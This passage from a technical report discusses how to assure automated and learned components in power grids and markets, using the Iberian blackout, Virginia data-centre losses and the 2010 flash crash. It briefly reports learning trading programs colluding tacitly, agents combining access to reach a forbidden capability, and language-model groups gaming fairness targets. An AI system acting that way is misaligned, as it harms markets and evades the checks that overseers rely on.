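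Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, puts more weight on the violations. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it says that the disconnections that set off the blackout were incorrect and that conventional plants failed to absorb enough reactive power. Red Eléctrica was responsible for running the grid, so it has an interest in this account. It also says that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant complied. That assumption needed checking, and the plants' operating records could have shown it was false. The expert panel didn't assign liability and concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout.

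An AI controller could easily make the same kind of contribution. Suppose a learned trading system cuts a solar farm's output whenever the price goes below zero. It might pass every test of profit and forecasting accuracy. But if that farm and a hundred others under similar control run at a fixed power factor, they all stop absorbing reactive power within the same minute. The assurer would need to ask how fast output can change across all the farms and how that affects the voltage.

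### Data centres that count to three

The data centres in Virginia disconnected because of two protective systems that each made sense alone. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230 kV line. The controls disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves within a second or so. This fault was permanent. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the attempts caused six dips in voltage over 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

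Data centres ride out such dips on backup power, and some also count them. A typical scheme moves the whole site to backup power after three dips in one minute and keeps it there until somebody switches it back by hand. This makes sense for the operator, because repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail.

The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and some 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and none of the grid's own equipment had disconnected them. Both the line's controls and the data centres' protection had worked properly. Finding the hazard required comparing the timing of the reconnection attempts with the counting rule. If the attempts had been spaced so that no minute contained three dips, this scheme would not have acted.

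The grid withstood the event. The frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 Hz, and operators switched off some equipment to bring the voltage down. The event was therefore a warning that did unusually little harm. A similar event followed in February 2025, again with a loss of about 1,500 MW.

In response to these and other losses, NERC prepared its most serious type of alert for publication on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), which contains the draft, says existing planning studies had not predicted these losses. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting data on how data centres respond to faults, installing recorders and studying stability every year. The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for leaving the actions undone. The alert didn't bind the data centres.

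NERC wants planners to treat growth in a data centre's demand, and changes to its settings, as reasons to repeat reliability studies. This would address a gap in many approval rules. A similar rule would require a review when the charging company grows.

Eleven weeks after the planned publication date, Virginia had its largest disconnection so far, the 3,800 MW loss in July 2026. According to preliminary findings, a connector failed on another 230 kV line, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. (The two figures add up to more than 3,800 MW because all three are estimates.) The first group's protection had caused the high voltage that triggered the second group's, much as in Spain.

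A PJM official said that the data centres were too sensitive and were "disconnecting too early". An operator may see protecting its customers' servers as its job, and a setting that is sensible for one building can be dangerous when many buildings use it. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and it introduced voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

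The first mandatory standards for data centres will cover connection requirements and data for grid models, but Wharton does not expect minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027, three years after the first event. Until then, an assurer near a cluster of data centres should ask for their actual protection settings. Many of these servers run AI, but the software in ordinary protection equipment disconnected them.

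### Programs that react to one another

An *optimiser* is a component that keeps adjusting its decisions to get the best result, such as the lowest charging bill. When two optimisers respond to each other, a small error in one can grow with each response.

The charger scheduler and the electricity market form such a loop. Suppose again that every extra 100 MW of demand adds $1 to the price. Suppose also that the scheduler checks the price every few minutes, starting more chargers when it is below normal and pausing some when it is above. With 300,000 homes, the scheduler shifts demand by 66 MW for every dollar the price differs from normal. If the price falls $1 below normal for an unrelated reason, the chargers push it to 66 cents above normal, then 44 cents below, then 29 cents above, and the swing soon disappears.

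With 500,000 homes, the scheduler moves 110 MW for every dollar. The same $1 fall now leads to a price $1.10 above normal, then $1.21 below, then $1.33 above. In general, the size of the swing after *n* rounds is:

```
first error x (scheduler's response x market's response)^n
```

With 500,000 homes, the product in brackets is 1.1, so after ten rounds the swing is about $2.59. The loop becomes unstable when the product passes 1, at about 455,000 homes. Testing the scheduler alone would give only the first number in the brackets, and studying the market would give only the second, so the assurer has to do both and multiply the results. Real markets have limits and delays that change these figures, but swings that take longer to fade as the company grows are a strong warning of instability.

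The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had a loop of this kind. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report published that September by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that a mutual fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

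High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading increased the market's volume, which the selling program used as a measure of how much the market could absorb.

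That was a mistake because trading volume can rise without any new buyers. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until the total reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600.

The fall spread to individual shares. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from the shares' values shortly before. A five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the decline, and most prices recovered within the hour. The programs followed fixed rules, and the inquiry didn't attribute the crash to machine learning.

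Researchers and prosecutors have disagreed about the cause ever since. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the high-frequency traders didn't start the crash and behaved much as they had on the previous three days. An inspector watching any of them for unusual behaviour might therefore have seen nothing wrong. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a broken connection between markets. Traders who normally keep the price of the futures in line with a matching fund stopped doing so about a minute before the crash, so buyers in one market could no longer support the price in the other.

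US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. These accounts can all be partly true. The feedback between the selling program and trading volume plausibly contributed to the crash, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have caused the crash by itself.

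Trading programs that learn could create feedback loops that nobody wrote into the software. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and made higher profits than competition should allow, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some conditions, they learned to respond to price movements in a way that punished aggressive trading. In others, they all stopped using aggressive strategies too soon after a few bad results.

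*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) had found something similar with simulated sellers, which learned to keep prices high and to punish any seller that cut them. Both studies used simple learning methods in artificial markets, so they show that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. They also show that feedback doesn't always produce visible swings. A group of learning traders, or of power companies bidding to supply electricity, might settle into stable prices that are bad for everyone else. An assurer should look for instability and also compare the prices with what competition would produce.

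### One reserve with several users

The expert panel's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the Iberian cascade. Part of the difficulty was that different actions drew on the same margin. Operators reconnected lines to calm the swings in power, but this raised the voltage and left less margin for the next disturbance.

This is easy to miss because each user of a margin can correctly report that the margin is large enough. In an invented example, a small grid has 1,000 MW in reserve:

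| Component | Most it could need | Its team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | 400 MW | The reserve is 2.5 times what we need |
| Wind forecaster | 450 MW | The reserve is over twice what we need |
| Charger scheduler | 350 MW | The reserve is nearly three times what we need |
| All three together | 1,200 MW | Nobody has checked |

The teams have made no mistakes about their own components, but the grid could be 200 MW short.

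How often the shortage occurs depends on whether the three components need their maximum at the same time. If each needs its maximum in 1% of hours, independently of the others, all three coincide in one hour in a million, or about once in 114 years. But a cold, still evening can increase heating demand and reduce wind power, and cold batteries may need more charging. If all three reach their maximum in the same cold evening hours, the shortage occurs in 1% of hours, or nearly 88 hours a year.

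The assurer can find components that rely on the same reserve by listing, for each reserve, every component that relies on it and the most each could need. One organisation has to maintain the list, and for a power reserve it should be the grid operator. Two power lines that run side by side can also share spare capacity, since either may have to carry the other's load. Robotaxis in a fleet can share the spare capacity of one group of remote staff.

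Average use doesn't reliably show when a reserve is close to running out. A reserve that is 70% free on average may have almost nothing left for a few minutes each evening, so the operator should record the smallest amount left each day. If that amount keeps falling while each component's errors stay the same, the components are probably using the reserve at the same time, or more of them are relying on it.

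### Twenty copies of one mistake

In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail together because they share a model, data source, supplier or setting. For example, an error in a shared price feed could make chargers all start at the most expensive hour. In a synchronised response, the components also act together but are working correctly, as when chargers all start because the price is low.

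Suppose 20 banks each use a model that fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being one occasion on which the bank needs a correct answer. If the models fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail on the same occasion is:

```
(1/1,000)^20 = 1 in 10^60
```

That will never happen in practice. But if the 20 models are copies with the same fault, and the same conditions trigger it in all of them, the chance is 1 in 1,000.

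A supervisor can't tell these two situations apart from ordinary performance records, because each bank's failure rate is the same in both. Over 1,000 demands, each bank can expect one failure, which makes 20 across the 20 banks. With copies, all 20 failures happen at once, whereas with independent models they are scattered over about 20 occasions, and on each one the other 19 banks still have a correct answer.

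Most real cases lie in between. Reliability engineers often use a simple model in which a fraction of each component's failures, called *beta*, comes from a cause that affects all the components. If beta is 5%, the chance that all 20 fail together is about 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. That is much lower than with identical copies, but still far higher than the 1 in 10^60 for independent failures. Having 40 banks instead of 20 would hardly reduce it, because adding components doesn't remove the shared cause. Beta is difficult to estimate for learned models, which have a short history and change often.

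The power failures include likely examples. Some large Spanish generators seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support instead of using the full range in the grid rules. In data from two makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, rooftop systems tended to disconnect as the grid's voltage rose. A slightly wrong default does little harm on one roof, but when a manufacturer ships it to every customer, it applies across a whole region.

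Learned components may share something less obvious, such as training data. Two banks can buy models from different suppliers that trained them on the same historical loans. If those loans don't cover a particular kind of recession, both models may underestimate losses when one occurs, and the differences in code and supplier give little protection.

Comparing the models' worst days can reveal such links. Suppose two demand forecasters each have 1,000 days of results, and the assurer lists the 10 days on which each made its largest errors. If their errors were unrelated, the lists would share 0.1 days on average. If the lists share six days, the forecasters probably have the same weakness or use the same faulty weather data. Some days are hard for any forecaster to predict, but shared errors on those days still matter if both forecasters protect the same reserve.

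The comparison can only find weaknesses that past conditions have exposed. The assurer also needs to list what the components share, including the model version, training data, supplier and default settings, and ask what would happen if each item were wrong. If rival companies own the components, a regulator or shared supplier may be the only one able to complete the list.

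## Deciding when component evidence is enough

Testing components together is slow and expensive, and often unnecessary. Adding one 7 kW charger doesn't require a simulation of the European grid, but adding half a million might. The assurer needs a way to tell these cases apart.

A component's test results apply in service only if its surroundings stay close to the tested conditions once the component and others like it start to act. An assurer has good reason to expect this when five conditions hold together:

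- The component's authority is bounded, so even its worst possible output does limited damage.
- The component accounts for a small share of the total that matters, such as a grid's reserve or a market's trading volume.
- Its failures are independent of its peers' failures.
- Its outputs don't come back to it through other components before a person or a slower control can step in.
- Its surroundings stay inside the assumptions under which engineers tested it.

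A component's authority is what it could do, which may be far more than what it usually does. A scheduler that normally moves 50 MW but could move 3,500 MW has authority over 3,500 MW. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of large general-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure, uses the term *bounded deployment* for an AI system whose operators have deliberately restricted its authority, connections and possible reach, for instance by giving it narrow permissions and requiring a person to approve some of its actions. The mechanism that enforces such a limit should be outside the learned model.

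One condition is rarely enough on its own. A company with 20,000 home chargers controls 140 MW, less than 5% of the 3,000 MW reserve traditionally held in continental Europe. But if 25 companies of that size respond to the same price, together they control 3,500 MW. A regulator who assessed each company separately would find only small shares.

### Contracts

A *contract* is a statement of what a component guarantees at its interface, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. If each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others, an engineer can work out a claim about the whole system without looking inside any of them. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a small example:

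| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its input is below 20 | Its output is below twice its input |
| B | Its input is below 20 | Its output is below its input plus 15 |
| C | None | Its output is the sum of its two inputs |

We want to show that the system's output stays below 50 if its input is below 10. Suppose the input goes to both A and B, and C adds their outputs. An input below 10 meets the assumptions for both A and B, so A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25. The total is therefore below 45, which is within the limit of 50.

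The system can miss its target even if every component meets its contract, because the total also depends on how the components are connected. If an engineer feeds B from A's output instead, B's input is still below 20, so every assumption still holds. But B's output can now approach 35, and the total can approach 55.

Guarantees for learned components usually come with a probability, and the probability that can be assured for all of them together falls as components are added. If two components each keep their guarantee 99% of the time, both keep it at least 98% of the time. With 50 such components, the assurer can be sure only that all the guarantees hold at least half the time, unless there is evidence about how the failures coincide.

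Contracts could make frequent retraining easier to assure. Zheng and colleagues argue that a new version of a component need not trigger verification of the whole system if it meets the same contract and the information it passes on keeps the same meaning. This works only if the contract covers everything that other components rely on the component for. For example, a contract might require a demand forecaster's average error to stay below 2%. A retrained version could meet that contract but make its largest errors on cold evenings, and the grid may then run short of reserves.

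### Guarantees that depend on each other

Components often need to assume something about each other. The charger scheduler and the electricity market might have these contracts:

- If demand changes by at most 100 MW, the market changes the price by at most $1.
- If the price changes by at most $1, the scheduler changes demand by at most 100 MW.

We can't infer from the two contracts that both will stay within their limits, even if both contracts are true. If demand jumps by 500 MW and the price by $5, neither assumption holds, so neither guarantee applies and nobody has broken a contract. In *Modular Certification*, a study of aircraft software for NASA, Rushby (2001) warned that inferences of this kind are "circular and potentially unsound".

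Engineers can repair the argument by basing each contract on the previous five-minute interval. Under one contract, if demand changed by at most 100 MW in one interval, the price changes by at most $1 in the next. Under the other, if the price changed by at most $1, demand changes by at most 100 MW in the next. If both start within their limits, they stay within them in every later interval. Mathematicians call this *induction*, and Rockwell Collins' contract-checking tool, AGREE, uses a form of it.

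The repaired argument still fails if an outside event breaks the chain. For example, if a power station disconnects and the price jumps by $5, neither contract applies any longer. The assurer then has to ask whether the disturbance will die away or grow.

### Loops that shrink a disturbance

A component's *gain* is the largest factor by which it can magnify a disturbance. The *small-gain theorem* states that a feedback loop is stable if the product of its components' gains is less than 1.

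Suppose a learned controller has a gain of 0.5 and the equipment it controls has a gain of 1.5. The product is 0.75, so a disturbance of size 1 comes back no larger than 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42. Even if all these effects add up, the total has a limit:

```
1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + ... = 1 / (1 - 0.75) = 4
```

The developers then retrain the controller to respond more strongly, which raises its gain to 0.8. The equipment's gain is still 1.5, so the product is now 0.8 x 1.5 = 1.2. The bound grows on every trip round the loop, to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, so the sum has no limit and the guarantee no longer holds. The new controller might well have scored better in its own tests, since a controller that responds more strongly often tracks its target more closely.

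Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the loop is unstable. A gain describes the worst case, and two components may have their worst cases in different conditions:

| | Slow disturbances | Fast disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's gain | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Equipment's gain | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If both components respond in proportion to a disturbance, engineers can multiply their gains separately for each speed. The largest product here is 0.16, so the loop is comfortably stable, even though the two worst-case gains multiply to 1.2. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (Huang, Häberle and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a system that fails a more general test may still be stable.

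Price swings in the example of the scheduler with 500,000 homes did grow once the product passed 1, because that example used the exact response of the chargers and the market at every step instead of an upper bound. Engineers seldom know the exact response of real components, so a failed small-gain test is a reason to do a finer calculation or to test the components together.

The theorem is particularly hard to apply to large neural networks. A verifier may be able to prove only a loose upper bound on a network's gain, perhaps 5 when the true value is 0.5, so many stable loops would fail the test.

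### Grid equipment that engineers can certify locally

A small-gain calculation needs figures for everything in the loop. Passivity, a property of some electrical equipment, is more convenient. A component is *passive* if it can't give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has taken in since. A resistor is passive because it turns energy into heat, and so is a capacitor, which stores energy and returns it.

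When engineers connect two passive components, the energy that leaves one enters the other. If *P* is the power flowing from component 1 to component 2, then:

```
growth of energy stored in 1  <=  -P
growth of energy stored in 2  <=   P
growth of the total           <=   0
```

The flows cancel in the same way with 3,000 components, whoever made them, so engineers can check each component separately and connect them freely. For disturbances to die away rather than just stop growing, something in the network also has to use up energy.

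For equipment such as a solar farm, which gives out more energy than it takes from the grid, the test concerns the response to small disturbances around normal operation. When the voltage wobbles, the equipment must not add energy to the wobble. Whether it does depends largely on the software in its *converter*, the electronic device that connects panels, batteries and chargers to the grid. A learned controller in a converter would have to pass the same test.

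Some technical rules already use this idea. Huang and colleagues list requirements for *grid-forming* converters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. The Finnish grid operator Fingrid asks for passive behaviour between 0 and 47 Hz and between 53 and 250 Hz. The US consortium UNIFI asks for it from roughly 4 to 40 Hz, and NERC from 0 to 300 Hz.

Fingrid probably left the gap around 50 Hz, the normal frequency of European grids, deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a typical grid-forming converter isn't passive near that frequency. *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (2026) also reports that practical grid-forming controllers rarely meet the strict passivity condition, and proposes an adjusted test that more of them can pass. *Decentralized Small Gain and Phase Stability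 Conditions for Grid-Forming Converters* (2025) reports that another local test, which combines gain with timing, has trouble with these converters at low frequencies. *Next-Generation Grid Codes* (2026) proposes conditions that regulators could write into connection rules and that would make the system stable if every device met them. Local certification is therefore a serious prospect for power equipment, but much of the work is still mathematics and simulation.

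Engineers can also measure how far a component falls short of being passive and offset the shortage with a surplus elsewhere. A converter with a shortage of 0.2 can safely connect to a network with a surplus of 0.3. Two such converters at the same point have a combined shortage of 0.4, so the pair fails the test although each would pass alone. Because components share the surplus, someone has to track how much each one uses.

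### The same device on a busier line

A local certificate can also become invalid when the network around the device changes. In *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that heavier loading on a line reduces the range of droop settings they can certify. Droop controls how strongly a converter adjusts its voltage when its reactive power changes.

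In a test of two converters joined by one line, the voltages settled after a disturbance when both settings were 0.3. With settings of 1.1 and 1.0, the certificate no longer applied, and the simulated system was unstable.

Under their formula, the certified range can shrink quickly as power flow increases. If the voltages at both ends of that line are equal and the line carries a quarter of its theoretical maximum, the largest certified setting is about 1.5. At half the maximum, it is about 0.3. A converter set to 0.5 would therefore lose its certificate as the line carried more power, even if nobody changed it.

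Passivity has a clear meaning at an electrical connection because energy flows through it. Prices, loan decisions and advice have no natural equivalent of energy. To apply passivity to them, an engineer would have to find a quantity that behaves like stored energy and show that no component can increase the total. The certificates for converters are therefore little help with trading programs or credit models.

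### Approving an aircraft part once

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or flight management. Many newer designs run several functions on shared computers, an arrangement called *integrated modular avionics*. Manufacturers want to have a part approved once and reuse it in many aircraft. Aviation Today's *Perspectives* (2005) reported the certification of the first reusable software component, made by Rockwell Collins.

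Under EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), a supplier can earn credit for evidence about a module or program on its own. Each module has a *usage domain*, a complete list of the conditions its users must meet. A program's developer shows that the program meets those conditions, and the company that assembles the system checks that all the programs together meet them too.

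In a hypothetical example, a shared computer can give programs up to 80% of its processing time, and three programs each need 30%. Any two fit together, but all three need 90%. The final check finds this by adding the three figures, without repeating each program's tests.

This works only if the programs can't affect each other in ways that nobody has listed. The computer has to keep them apart, which engineers call *partitioning*. A faulty program must not be able to overwrite another's memory or take its processing time. EASA wants the separation to be as good as if each function had its own computer. Rushby, in *Compositional Assurance*, also asks for assurance that engineers haven't overlooked an interface, for example where two programs influence each other through the machine they control.

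Even in aviation, reusing a part doesn't remove the need to approve the whole. EASA rejects free-standing letters of acceptance for software parts and instead gives approval for a specific aircraft design or change, or under a separate authorisation for equipment. The American counterpart, the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval* (2010), relies on equivalent industry guidance. Rushby noted in an older set of slides, *Compositional Certification*, that the FAA certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and had only weak mechanisms for components.

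In a 2001 report, Rushby used Concorde's tyres to show why component evidence may not be enough. In normal operation, the tyres affected the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and heat after take-off. But pieces of a burst tyre could pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No specification of the tyre's normal interfaces would have included this hazard, and it might not exist in another aircraft. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and proposed a narrower version for software on shared computers.

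In that version, contracts also cover what each component does after a failure. Rushby ranks failures by severity and requires that a fault in one component never cause a worse one in another. A charging company could easily break this rule by setting every charger to start at 2 am if the price feed stops. Losing the feed is a minor fault, but with 500,000 homes it would cause a 3,500 MW jump in demand.

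Rushby also advised against designs in which one component stops and waits for another to reply, because the reply may never come. Waymo's confirmation checks at junctions where the traffic lights were out had this weakness.

### The dispute over parts and wholes

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method for finding hazards, holds that safety is a property of the whole system. A tester can measure a demand forecaster's accuracy, but its safety depends on the reserves, the operators and the other forecasters. Hazards can also arise when every component works as its designers intended, as happened when the grid in Virginia lost data-centre demand in 2024.

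Supporters of modular certification can accept all of this, because they approve a part for certain properties and use a separate argument to show that the parts fit together. The disagreement is about whether anyone can make that argument without examining the whole system each time.

Recent papers on AI agents mostly support the system view. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. For example, if one agent can obtain a substation's password and another can open a remote connection to the substation, together they could change its settings.

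The proof uses a deliberately small counterexample, which is enough to disprove the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole. The paper also concludes that better component design can't solve the problem. That may be right for rules that apply only within each agent, but a rule about the connections between agents could still help, such as one that stops the first agent from passing passwords to the second. Contracts and partitioning are rules of this kind.

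*Position* (2026) reports three problems in groups of language models that discuss a decision or combine their answers. Results changed with the order in which the models contributed, early judgements spread whether or not they were correct, and some groups met fairness targets by no longer doing the task properly. They persisted across different models and sizes. These problems are good reasons to test the models in such groups together, but weak evidence about a forecaster or a relay, which doesn't discuss its decisions with other components.

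*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that regulators should assess the deployed system rather than the AI model alone. Its preference for outside checks on learned components is consistent with Rushby's earlier proposal, which also required protection from outside the component.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. They conclude that component tests still work for parts whose inputs and outputs are stable, and that contract tests still work where one software service calls another. Engineers can also inject faults into the messages between agents. But none of these methods alone shows that a whole sequence of actions will be acceptable. The review counted papers and didn't judge their quality, so this conclusion rests more on the reviewers' reasoning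 than on measurement.

The avionics example is persuasive mainly because one company assembles the system, knows every program on the shared computer and can refuse any that doesn't fit. A grid operator has less control, since it can set connection rules but may not know what software runs behind each connection. In a financial market, nobody has a complete list of the trading programs. The system view is therefore the safer starting point for infrastructure, and an assurer who wants to rely on component evidence should have to show that the five conditions hold.

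### Applying the conditions

The table applies the conditions to typical versions of five components, with the charger scheduler at two sizes. "Depends" means the assurer needs facts about the particular site or market.

| Component | Bounded authority | Small share | Independent failures | No fast feedback | Surroundings as tested | Is component evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory load forecaster | Holds | Depends | Depends | Holds | Fails in extreme weather | Usually, in ordinary weather |
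| Learned protection relay | Holds | Depends | Fails if many relays share a model | Fails | Fails if neighbours disconnect | No |
| Credit model used by many banks | Holds for each bank | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails in a new kind of recession | Only for one bank's routine lending |
| Trading algorithm | Depends | Depends | Fails | Fails | Fails in a stressed market | Rarely |
| Charger scheduler, 20,000 homes | Holds | Holds | Depends | Holds | Holds | Yes for the national grid, if few rivals follow the same price |
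| Charger scheduler, 500,000 homes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |

Component evidence is more likely to be enough for the forecaster because staff review its forecasts before they affect the grid. This review protects the grid only if staff have the time and knowledge to disagree with a forecast. If they accept every forecast without checking it, the software has more influence over the grid than its documented role suggests. The assurer also needs to know whether other forecasters that rely on the same reserve use the same weather data.

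A relay may control only one switch, but opening that switch can quickly change the voltage at neighbouring plants, as in the Iberian blackout. If hundreds of relays ran copies of one learned model, they could also all misjudge the same unusual disturbance. Component tests are necessary, but the assurer also needs to study the relay together with the settings of the equipment around it.

Whether component evidence is enough for the credit model depends on the claim. A bank can use its own records to show that the model ranks ordinary applicants well, but not that the banking system will cope if every lender makes the same mistake. There is also a slow feedback loop. If all the banks stop lending in one town, house prices may fall there, which makes the existing loans riskier. Supervisors have months to notice if one of them looks at all the banks together.

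A trading algorithm's authority is bounded only if its orders have a fixed limit. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash limited its orders to a percentage of trading volume, which isn't a fixed limit. Even a small program reacts within fractions of a second to the same prices as its rivals. A very low cap in a very large market might make component evidence sufficient, but the firm would have to justify the cap with market data.

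With 20,000 homes, the scheduler's 140 MW is above the 50 MW threshold on the company's dependency map, so the company has to check the effect on the national grid. The check goes well. If every extra 100 MW adds $1 to the price, the chargers add $1.40 to the 2 am price, which stays below the 4 am price. A $1 price error shrinks to about 4 cents after one trip round the loop.

The same fleet can still overload a street transformer if too many of its chargers are on one street, so the component's share has to be small in every layer it affects.

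### How a sound decision goes out of date

Suppose the company launches with 20,000 homes and decides, correctly, that component evidence is enough for the national grid. It also decides that its share of the 3,000 MW reserve should stay below 10%. The number of homes then doubles every year:

| Homes | What changes | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | The chargers pass 10% of the reserve | 1.1 |
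| 143,000 | Starting them all at 2 am makes it as expensive as 4 am | 2.8 |
| 429,000 | Starting them all together can use the whole reserve | 4.4 |
| 455,000 | Price swings begin to grow instead of fading | 4.5 |

The decision that component evidence is enough can become invalid even if the software doesn't change, so neither the component's test reports nor a review of its updates would reveal the problem.

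A condition can also stop holding because of somebody else's actions. A supplier may sell one bank's credit model to nine others, or a rival charging company may start to follow the same price. The grid operator may reduce its reserve because demand forecasts have improved, making 140 MW a larger share of the reserve. None of these changes would appear in the component's own records.

The company can make the decision easier to check by recording the figures behind it. For example, it could write, "For effects on the national grid, component tests are sufficient up to 42,000 homes, as long as the reserve is at least 3,000 MW and rivals that follow the same price have less than 150 MW under their control." Later readers could then compare these figures with current ones, which they couldn't do with only "Component tests are sufficient."

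## Calculating how far a failure can spread

If evidence about the component isn't enough, the assurer has to estimate how far a failure could spread beyond it. Nobody can calculate this for all of a country's infrastructure, so analysts choose a model that includes only some of the ways failures spread. If the model omits an important one, it can produce a precise but falsely reassuring estimate.

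| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 check | Flows and limits | A pass or fail for each single loss | Ignores several losses at once |
| Power-flow simulation | A grid model and rules for when lines disconnect | Sequences of failures and the demand lost | Includes only some causes of failure |
| Branching model | Records of past outages | The average spread | Can't show which line fails next |
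| Coupled-network model | A list of which nodes depend on which | The loss at which both networks collapse | Ignores flows and useful control |
| Clearing model | Each firm's debts and resources | Who gets paid and who loses | Keeps prices fixed |
| Fire-sale model | Each firm's holdings and the effect of sales on prices | Further sales and losses | Price effects are hard to estimate in a crisis |

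### Losing any one line

Grid operators start with a rule called *N-1*. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and power stations, must survive the loss of any one of them. An engineer checks this by removing each element in turn from a computer model, recalculating the power flows and looking for anything above its limit.

Suppose three identical lines run side by side to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. They carry 60 MW each until a learned scheduler finds cheaper power at the far end and raises the flow to 70 MW each. If one line fails, the other two share the total:

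```
60 MW each:  180 MW in total, so 180 / 2 =  90 MW on each survivor
70 MW each:  210 MW in total, so 210 / 2 = 105 MW on each survivor
```

In the first case, the two remaining lines can carry the load. In the second, both are overloaded, and as soon as one disconnects, the last line has to carry 210 MW and disconnects too. Before the failure, each line was 30 MW below its limit, so a test that checked only those limits would have passed the scheduler. The scheduler needs a limit of 200 MW for all three lines together, or about 67 MW each.

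Even this limit does not allow for forecast error. If the scheduler plans for 198 MW and demand is 5% higher, the lines carry about 208 MW, and losing one puts 104 MW on each of the others.

The N-1 check doesn't show how bad a failed case would become. It also covers only single losses, because the number of combinations grows quickly as more losses are considered together. A grid with 614 lines needs 614 checks for single losses, 188,191 for pairs and more than 38 million for groups of three. But one storm, or one faulty update to a shared model, can remove several elements at once.

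### Simulating the cascade step by step

A power-flow simulation follows what happens after the first failure. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, use a typical loop:

1. Remove the lines that failed first.
2. If the grid has split into islands, balance supply and demand in each one, cutting off customers if necessary.
3. Calculate the flow on every remaining line.
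4. Disconnect some or all of the overloaded lines.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the cascade has ended.

Each run produces a sequence of failures and the amount of demand lost. Analysts repeat the run thousands of times with different first failures and levels of demand.

The rule in step 4 can change the answer completely. In this model, a line at 150% of its limit or more always disconnects. Between 100% and 150%, the chance of disconnecting rises linearly from 0% to 100%, so a line at 105% has a 10% chance. With two surviving lines at 105 MW, the chance that at least one disconnects is 1 - 0.9 x 0.9, or 19%. If only one does, the other then carries 210 MW and is certain to disconnect too.

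The 19% figure holds only if the simulation stops after a round without a new failure. If it continues until no line is overloaded, each line faces another 10% chance of failing in every round, and a collapse becomes certain unless somebody reduces the flow. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), a study of the Balearic Islands, counts a line as overloaded once it reaches 90% of its limit. By that stricter definition, even the lines that held at 90 MW would be overloaded.

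Many simulations use *DC power flow*, a set of simplified equations that assume normal voltage everywhere. They can be solved quickly enough to make thousands of runs practical, but they could not have reproduced the high voltages of the Iberian blackout. *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) distinguishes such models from simpler ones that include only connections and from dynamic ones that represent how equipment behaves over time. A dynamic model can include a fast rise in voltage if the analyst knows how each plant's controls respond, which is often hard to find out.

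One of the best-known simulations, OPA, also represents how a grid changes over the years. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) explains that OPA is named after the institutions that developed it, which are Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, and the University of Alaska. A fast loop simulates the cascades, while a slow loop gradually raises demand and generating capacity, and strengthens the lines involved in each blackout.

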